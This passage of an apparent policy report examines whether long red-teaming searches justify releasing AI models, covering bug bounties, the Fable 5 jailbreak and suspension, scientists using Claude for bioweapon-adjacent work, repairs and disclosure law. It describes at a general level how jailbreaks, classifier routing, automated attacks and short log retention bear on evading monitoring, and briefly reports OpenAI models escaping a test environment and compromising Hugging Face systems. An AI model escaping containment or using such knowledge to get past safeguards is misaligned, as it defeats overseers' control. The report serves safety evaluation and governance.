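A simple calculation shows why the middle matters. Suppose that a model multiplies anyone's odds of completing a project by four.

| Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (novice) | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| 30% (some training) | 63% | 33 |
| 95% (expert) | 98.7% | 3.7 |

The figures are invented, and the model may not help everyone by the same factor. But they show how a trial with novices could find almost no effect even if the same model helped a disgruntled graduate student a lot. There are far more novices than graduate students, so a tiny gain for each novice could still matter in total, unless nearly all of them would fail even with the model's help.

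#### What counts as already available

Most of these studies compare a model with the internet, but by late 2026 an attacker's alternative may be another model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used Beam, the company's new model, and others used Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial included no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance.

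A developer can use this comparison before release to judge how much risk one more model would add. But the comparison can make any new model look harmless if an equally helpful one is already out. If each company compares its model with the last one released, the total risk can rise substantially even though no single release appears to add much.

### Five worrying cases at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. It says it knows of no other company that had published such evidence. It did not name the institutions or countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

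| Research | What the classifiers did | Claude's help |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, in ways that could make it more harmful | Blocked the funding application | Later, editing of research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical, over several weeks |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
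| A catalogue of animal venoms and software to improve on them | Mostly allowed it | Work on both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it | Research and progress reports |

All five projects could also have peaceful uses, such as vaccines or painkillers. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" and told The New York Times that the company was not seeing users who announced that they wanted to kill everybody. Some details were still suspicious. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, and the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in official reports.

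The cases partly support the third premise, because they show that people with real expertise and laboratories want to use these models and will evade restrictions to do so. They give much less support to the fifth. Anthropic estimates that the help with bird flu was limited, and making a weapon would take far more than a grant application. Anthropic says it does not regard the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

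They also show that the time a jailbreak takes can matter little to such users, none of whom needed to break Claude's strongest safeguards. In three of the five cases, the classifiers allowed most or all of the work. They allowed the poxvirus application because the research had legitimate uses and focused explicitly on weakening the virus. They allowed most of the venom and toxin work because Anthropic had designed them to keep known weapons of mass killing away from novices, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds. In the chikungunya case, the platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

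Anthropic concludes that companies should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Although Anthropic sells this kind of access and outsiders can't check its account of the cases, the conclusion fits the facts it reports, because no classifier can determine a scientist's intentions from a reasonable question.

### Which attackers and which models

For complete novices, the weakest premise is that the instructions would help them much. The best laboratory trial found at most a small benefit, even with the classifiers off, so a quick jailbreak of a mid-2025 model would probably not have made a novice a serious threat. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, and no comparable trial of those models has appeared.

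The argument is more convincing when applied to people with some training in biology. They can judge a model's answers, and there is growing evidence that they benefit from its help, although that evidence comes from written work. They could probably match the testers if the model's weights are public or its safeguards are weak. Against the best-defended closed models, they would need help from a skilled jailbreaker or a published technique that the developer hasn't yet blocked.

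State weapons programmes already employ experts and can pay people to work on a jailbreak for months. A model might still save them time or help them attempt something new, but it would make almost no difference to them whether the jailbreak took ten minutes or seven hours.

A short jailbreak time is most alarming when the model is recent and very capable, the developer has released it without fixing the flaw, and the likely user is a partly trained scientist. Before late 2024, no model could write a feasible protocol in UK AISI's tests, so a ten-minute jailbreak of a model from that period was mainly an embarrassment for its developer.

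## Does a long search without success show that a model is safe?

When testers attack a model for hundreds or thousands of hours and fail, its developer usually cites those hours as a reason to release it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Skilled testers searched for many hours.
2. They found no universal jailbreak.
3. Real attackers are no more able or patient than the testers.
4. Any jailbreak that remains is so slow and costly to find that the company can detect the attack and stop it.
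5. The company can therefore release the model.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. Its aim was to make them "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone used them at scale. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it expected its hacking classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Because Anthropic claimed only to delay and detect jailbreaks, finding one doesn't by itself refute the claim. But several days is a short delay for someone planning a weapons project that takes months, so safety depends mostly on detection.

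### The argument applied to weapons

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the fullest written version of this argument for CBRN weapons. It assumes that an attacker needs a model's help for weeks or months, then examines how they could keep a universal jailbreak working for that long.

An attacker could use a public jailbreak. Anthropic expected that, with its bounty, monitoring and quick repairs, an effective one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or three to six days a month. An attacker could also find a private jailbreak, but would have to do so well before all the bounty hunters, red-teamers and hobbyists looking for the same thing, which Anthropic thought unlikely. It also thought an attacker was unlikely to buy one on the black market, partly because doing so adds to the risk of getting caught.

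The bounty is meant to make selling a jailbreak to Anthropic more attractive than selling it to a criminal. The top reward was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours. In the public demonstration of February 2025, the four people who passed all eight levels needed about 50 hours on average, and at least 33. If the time of everyone who failed is included, there were four successes in about 3,700 hours of work, or one for every 925 hours, which lowers the expected pay to about $28 an hour.

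The estimate of one day in five to ten was a forecast, not a measurement. That rate also protects people only if attackers can't save up their questions, and someone could send "dozens of queries" in an afternoon. Anthropic answers that a novice will run into problems during the work and need to come back for more advice. That is plausible for a novice, but less so for a trained scientist who already knows what to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a small amount of help is enough, and when an attacker takes a route to a weapon that its classifiers weren't built around.

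### What Anthropic knew when it released Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch announcement's passage on hacking, the company said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, and that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. The system card gives the details.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
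|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single exchanges, which then sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days looking for a universal jailbreak, and five more adapting an earlier attack | One serious task completed and several simpler ones, but no universal jailbreak |
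| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | No jailbreaks |

Participants therefore spent the 1,000 hours attacking an older model, not Fable 5. The older model was behind the same classifier and a slightly different version of a second detector, which reads signals from inside the model. Anthropic discloses this in the system card and lists it among the reasons for caution. The card also puts the total "on the order of" 1,000 hours, which is vaguer than the announcement's "over 1,000".

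The private bounty did use Fable 5, but it was probably much smaller than the public one. If its testers worked at the public bounty's pace of about 100 attempts an hour, and each submission was one attempt, 2,000 submissions would have taken 20 hours. The testing may have taken longer, since a submission can take several attempts. Even so, that much testing gives little reason for confidence in the model that Anthropic released.

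Participants also had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A paying customer with API access could do both.

By the H/3 rule, 1,000 hours without success imply that this group would need at least 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's testers had a partial jailbreak within hours. The two results are compatible because a technique that gets answers to single questions achieves much less than one that gets the model to complete whole hacking operations, and because UK AISI's testers are much more skilled at this than most bounty hunters. UK AISI warned that it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test in a short period, so its times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

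The testing supports the claim that Fable 5 was harder to misuse for hacking than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. Anthropic built the attacker, and the tasks were simple, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### Biology at the launch

The announcement gives no red-teaming hours for biology. Anthropic had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons for some time. It said it was no longer certain this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. So it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked dangerous.

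The protection for biology works differently from the one for hacking, and it needs different evidence. For hacking, Anthropic tried to separate dangerous requests from useful ones, then asked testers to find the mistakes. It gave up much of the useful work in biology to make fewer mistakes. An attacker who disguised a dangerous question as an ordinary biology question would usually still have got the weaker model.

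In the biology part of the system card, Anthropic (2026) judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be "low but still not negligible". For new kinds of weapon, it rated the risk as low but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty. It thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Red-teaming the public product would not reduce that risk.

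### The suspension

#### The first public claim

Shortly after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives, among other subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information anyone could find. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms.

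Anthropic's reply is plausible, because an excited tester could easily miss the notice that Opus 4.8 had answered instead. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and its strict definition of a jailbreak required meaningful help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

#### Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called Trump administration officials about the researchers' report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

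Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. It isn't clear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

#### The directive

The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the model down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. At about 5.30 p.m. the government sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic.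 The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m., three days after its launch.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that weekend that a "highly credible" partner had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

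Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject with it. Nobody has published evidence for the suspicion, but if it was correct, a real attacker had matched the testers within days.

#### Anthropic's reply

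Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it would comply but disagreed. It said the technique was narrow and had turned up a small number of minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It also said that governments, outside organisations and its own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release any model.

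Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending computer systems need a model to answer. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reader, but she is an outside specialist.

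The bug-bounty firm 0DIN soon claimed to have more jailbreaks than Amazon. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the firm had worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same collection had yielded 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These counts don't separate trivial jailbreaks from serious ones, and 0DIN's business depends on jailbreaks. Still, the figures suggest that Fable 5 was much harder to break than its predecessors, and that finding a jailbreak that worked on it didn't require days of expert effort.

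#### The return

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that three less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.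 Anthropic said that testers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by that date.

### Who was right about the jailbreak

The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. If a small, cheap model can produce the same code, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests of smaller models itself, but it named the models, and the government and Amazon had the report and could have contradicted Anthropic.

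Anthropic's later decisions are consistent with its view. In July it published a list of what its hacking classifiers are meant to block, alongside its draft severity scale. Finding software flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers block only some of it. Later in the year Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it allows to look for flaws in source code. However, Anthropic wrote the list after the dispute, so the list isn't an independent standard for judging the dispute.

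Part of the government's complaint, made by Sacks, was that Anthropic had refused to act on a warning from a credible source. Anthropic is open to that objection because its safety argument rests on detecting and repairing jailbreaks. It could have released the new classifier first and argued about severity afterwards. But Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no details, and it is hard to repair a jailbreak in that time without knowing what it is.

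The claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak was still true, as far as anyone had reported, when Fable 5 came back. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether that was the right test, and more testing without success would not have settled the disagreement. Anthropic thought a release was acceptable as long as nobody could unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government acted on a single narrow finding because it considered the underlying model uniquely dangerous.

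It did expose a weakness in the fourth premise. Anthropic had promised detection, but it doesn't say that its own monitoring had noticed Amazon's researchers before the government called, and it apparently heard about the jailbreak from someone else. The researchers' requests may have looked like ordinary defensive work, and misuse of that kind is the hardest to spot.

### More people attack a model after release

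At most a few hundred people test a model before release. Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Even if real attackers are each no better than the testers, together they can spend far more hours trying.

If finding a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 hours of work on average, then under the constant-rate model a 1,000-hour bounty has about a 90 per cent chance of ending without one. The developer could then truthfully report a long search without success. But if 1,000 people each spend an hour a day trying after the release, they put in as many hours each day as the whole bounty did, and on average they find a jailbreak after ten days.

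These numbers are invented, and most members of the public are much less skilled than a bounty hunter, so their hours count for less. But the calculation shows why a fruitless search isn't enough by itself to justify a release. The search puts an upper limit on the estimated rate at which people find jailbreaks, but the number they find also depends on how many people are looking. This is also why Anthropic says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

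The third premise also depends on patience. Trajectory Labs spent about five days looking for a universal jailbreak, and 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on its task. A state weapons programme could assign a team for a year. Anthropic forecast that experts would need several days to succeed, which implies that such a team probably would.

### What the hours leave out

A search only covers what the testers were asked to look for. The Fable 5 testers attacked a set of hacking tasks, and the headline result counts only techniques that worked on most or all of those tasks. The narrower successes in the table don't affect that result, though one of them completed a task a real attacker might want done. In hacking, the company can reasonably say that an attacker with one narrow technique does limited damage. For a weapon, the damage depends on which step the technique unlocks and how many steps the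 attacker can already do alone.

Hours spent testing a model's safeguards against hacking requests also don't show how well its biology safeguards work. UK AISI's testers have found one model's biology safeguards much harder to break than its other safeguards, but a different model's could be easier to break than its others. A reader who sees "over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" in coverage of a model that might help with bioweapons could easily assume that testers spent those hours on bioweapons.

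The safeguards also change after the search ends. In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. It said it had checked that the new version generally still caught harmful and ambiguous research, but it did not report any hours of attack testing. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model, but the narrower classifier leaves more ways for a dangerous question to pass as harmless.

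Some gaps lie outside the tested product. The contractor traffic that Constantin described ran without bioweapon classifiers for eleven months, starting in May 2025, the same month Anthropic published its argument that the classifiers were adequate.

### Attackers improve

The result of a search can become outdated. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes a shifting balance between attackers and defenders. It notes that 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers in January 2026, while UK AISI found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April, and it attributes the change to a new generation of attacks.

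The gap between 1,700 hours and six hours is weak evidence that attacks improved, because other differences between the tests could explain it. The January test covered CBRN questions on one company's model, and the April test covered hacking on another's. The two groups of testers were also very different.

The testers' own experience is better evidence that attackers improve. Davies has said that his team responds to stronger defences with stronger attacks, and it has so far succeeded against every system it has tested. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also found that automation can reduce the human hours a successful attack takes. A developer that cites 1,000 hours of testing from the spring therefore has evidence only about the attacks people could make at that time.

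Developers also improve their defenses, so not every model gets easier to break as it ages. But attackers can choose when to attack, so a model is vulnerable if its developer falls behind for even part of the year.

### Layers, monitoring and repair

Developers reply that the search is only one part of their case that a model is safe. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak still has to get useful answers with it, avoid detection, and finish before the company fixes the flaw.

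#### Whether a jailbreak gives useful answers

Anthropic tested the first of these in 2025. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a virus. A third had only the internet, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Specialists graded the plans, and the group using the model without safeguards scored significantly higher than the other two. The group with the jailbreak scored no higher than the group with only the internet.

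This is encouraging, but the trial had only eight people in each group, ran into technical faults, and covered only one jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade a model's answers as much. UK AISI has found jailbroken answers to be nearly as accurate as those from a model without safeguards, so the safest reading is that the best jailbreaks don't degrade answers much, even though some others do.

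#### Whether the company notices in time

A long search makes an attacker easier to detect, because someone who needs 300 hours will usually trigger many blocks along the way. Monitoring does catch people, including the scientists in the five biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026. But they mostly weren't using jailbreaks, so we can't infer much from their cases about how quickly Anthropic would notice one.

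Anthropic deletes almost all records of Fable 5's traffic after 30 days, a limit that matters more for weapons than for hacking. If an attacker spreads a project over six months, the company can never see all of it at once unless it becomes suspicious early and keeps the records.

Anthropic's stated aim was to stop jailbreaks "before they are used at scale". This makes sense for hacking, where a criminal gains by attacking thousands of computers and the company can cut them off after the first few. Someone making a biological weapon doesn't need scale. Banning their account after they have a complete set of instructions doesn't take the instructions back, so the company has to notice before they have finished asking.

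#### Whether the repair is quick

Anthropic's tests suggest that repairs can be fast. In 2025 the company used attacks from the first half of a red-teaming programme, had a model write variations on them, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Training took less than an hour and checking took another hour or two, though releasing the new classifier could take days. Both sets of attacks came from the same programme, so they were probably similar. Anthropic expects some new kinds of attack to get around such repairs and to take weeks or months to fix.

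Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, longer than the one to ten days Anthropic had estimated for a quick repair. Much of that time went to negotiations with the government, so it isn't a fair measure of how long the repair took. But few developers could count on taking a model offline during a repair, and Anthropic did so only because of a legal order.

#### The comparison that matters

Whether delay and detection protect people from a weapon depends on whether the company can notice and repair a jailbreak before an attacker finishes using it. An attacker who needs to use the jailbreak for six weeks will lose access with most of the work undone if the company repairs it within ten days. But if the attacker needs only an afternoon, the company will be too late, even if the jailbreak took a year to find.

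A long search measures how long the jailbreak takes to find, but neither of these times. The search time matters mainly because a slow search gives the company more chances to notice. The argument is therefore strongest for a novice who needs months of help and weakest for a trained scientist who needs a few answers. Anthropic has published estimates of how long repairs take and how many hours its testers worked, but in its launch announcement and its two statements about the suspension, it gave no figure for how long it takes to notice a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

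## What happens after testers find a way through

When a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer's staff first try to reproduce it. Before choosing a response, they check whether it works more than once, how many dangerous questions it gets the model to answer, and which layer of the safeguards failed to stop it.

If the model itself answered too readily, the developer can retrain it to refuse. The new refusals apply wherever the model runs, but training takes time and can change other behaviour, so the developer has to repeat many earlier tests. Adjusting a classifier is usually faster, but a stricter one also blocks more harmless requests.

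The developer can also leave the flaw in place and offer the model only to vetted customers. It can delay the release to give staff time for a better repair, though competitors may gain a lead. Or it can accept the risk. Given UK AISI's record of finding jailbreaks, a company that insisted on a flawless model might never release one. Accepting the risk is easiest to defend when the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

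### Repairing and retesting

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of such repairs. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the biological safeguards meant for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans for them. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

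UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product's software, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and some by training its classifiers further. Several flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, so testers with access to only the model would have missed them.

According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. Those warnings would probably have gotten a user of the public product banned. OpenAI released both products that summer, so it accepted the remaining risk on the assumption that monitoring would catch an attacker. The testers couldn't check that assumption because bans were switched off. The institute's own post, *How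 we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, refers readers to the companies' accounts and gives no verdict on the safeguards.

A repair may block one technique but not others that exploit the same weakness. A classifier trained on the reported prompts learns to recognise those prompts and close variants, but a tester who understands why the attack worked can often write one that looks different. When government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers, the company restructured the safeguards to remove the underlying weakness instead of blocking the one technique. That is a better repair, but it takes more work, and nobody can be sure that it stops every related attack.

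If the developer retests with only the original attack, it learns only whether the repair stops that attack. It also needs to try variations and measure how many harmless requests the change blocks. The most informative retest has the people who found the flaw attack the repaired version again. UK AISI couldn't do this with the final version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic says outside teams find more complex flaws when they work with a company over a long period than in a single evaluation.

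Testers can also misjudge at first how serious a flaw is. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and initially thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, its team built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. But these were partly ordinary software flaws, and engineers can usually find and replace faulty code. It is much harder to find the part of a model that lets a jailbreak work.

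### When companies don't repair

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but outsiders often have no good way to tell them. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Even Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, gets an uneven response. Companies listen, but they dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

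Individual testers may get no response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but a tester who hears nothing doesn't know whether to retest, warn someone else or keep quiet.

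Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right, because some jailbreaks take much longer to fix than others. But slow fixes are a poor reason to refuse reports, because a company needs the earliest warning of the flaws that are hardest to fix.

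Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits and outside pressure both influence whether companies respond to reports. A record of the report could later help a victim prove negligence, though they offer no direct evidence that this fear has stopped a company from fixing a flaw. After the government suspended Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report such jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement, but its CBRN programme stayed closed. Outside pressure could plausibly explain the difference, but weapons instructions are also more dangerous to leak than most hacking techniques, so some of the difference may be justified.

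### Who may learn of a finding

In a typical biology bounty, only the tester and the company learn of a finding. Anthropic's CBRN programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, and OpenAI's terms are similar. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, it isn't clear whether the tester may warn them. The company running the bounty could warn them instead, since members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information, but the public doesn't know how often they do.

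Government testers can tell their own governments what they find, and UK AISI says one purpose of its red-teaming is to inform governments about AI risks. The public mostly relies on what the developer puts in the system card.

The case for secrecy is strong. Publishing a working jailbreak before the model is repaired could immediately help any attacker who can copy it. Publishing it afterwards still carries some risk, because similar jailbreaks may still work and other companies' models may have the same weakness. The answers it produced could be dangerous permanently, because repairing the model doesn't change the biology they describe.

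If a developer announces that it received a report, judged the flaw minor and fixed it, outsiders can't check any of this. Developers also have a reason to understate how serious a flaw is, because they advertise how well their models withstood testing. Secrecy also discourages some testers from reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some jailbreakers publish on X instead, where attackers can see the technique as soon as the company does.

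These two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A disclosure can give the model's name, the field, the severity, and the dates of the report and the repair without revealing the dangerous details, which are the prompt, the model's answer and sometimes the general method. Announcing that a particular model has an unrepaired flaw might encourage people to look for it, which is a good reason to wait for the repair, but not to stay silent for ever. Attackers already know that jailbreaks exist. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it had an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

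### A middle course

Software companies and security researchers had the same argument decades ago and settled on a compromise. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, based at an American software research institute, has taken reports of flaws, alerted the affected companies, given them time to make repairs and then published the details. The AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this approach can work for AI safeguards.

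Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would verify who was reporting, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the tester could describe the work publicly. The clearing house would also publish the number and severity of the jailbreaks found in each model and how long the repairs took.

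Until then, they ask developers to limit confidentiality agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs, and to let testers warn governments and other affected companies. They also want each developer to publish its grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both authors do work that would benefit from these proposals, but the proposals would also let outsiders check claims they now have to take on trust.

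The software compromise depends partly on the threat that the researcher or coordinator will publish anyway if a company takes too long over a repair. Nobody could responsibly publish a working jailbreak for weapons instructions, so a slow developer would have less to fear. The clearing house could still name the developer and report how many days overdue the repair was, and a regulator could set a deadline. The clearing house would also have to protect its collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

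### What the law requires

The main laws in Europe, California and New York don't require every frontier developer to have outsiders attack its model before release. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest.

| Rule | Outside testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories must arrange it for models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Published in July 2025; regulators have been able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 |
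| California's SB 53 | Large developers must state how far outside evaluators took part | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's rule after amendment | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out adversarial testing, but they can use their own staff. Companies can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which also commits them to using qualified independent evaluators. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Developers can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance in another way. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators,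 so officials may learn of findings that the public never sees.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report on each new model. In the report, they must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but they could lawfully answer that none were. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). This gives developers a reason to promise little, since they can be fined for skipping outside testing only if their framework commits them to it. California is still settling how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to affect AI governance in other states and countries.

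Both state laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, but a jailbreak that a tester found and nobody exploited would not normally count as one. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises doubts about how well American state laws cover even actual incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office and the public.

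### Voluntary agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had renegotiated the first two agreements. The agreements let the government evaluate models before release. CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the center's priorities. It also lists protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, even though the center tests American products for danger.

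President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this arrangement voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress.

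Less than two weeks later, the government forced Fable 5 offline. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. Adam Conner calls the system voluntary "in name only" in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His think tank consistently criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports him, since a company is unlikely to refuse a government request just after a competitor has lost its main product.

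Even if this is licensing in practice, it doesn't create a public duty to test. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether companies may still share them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). In late September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

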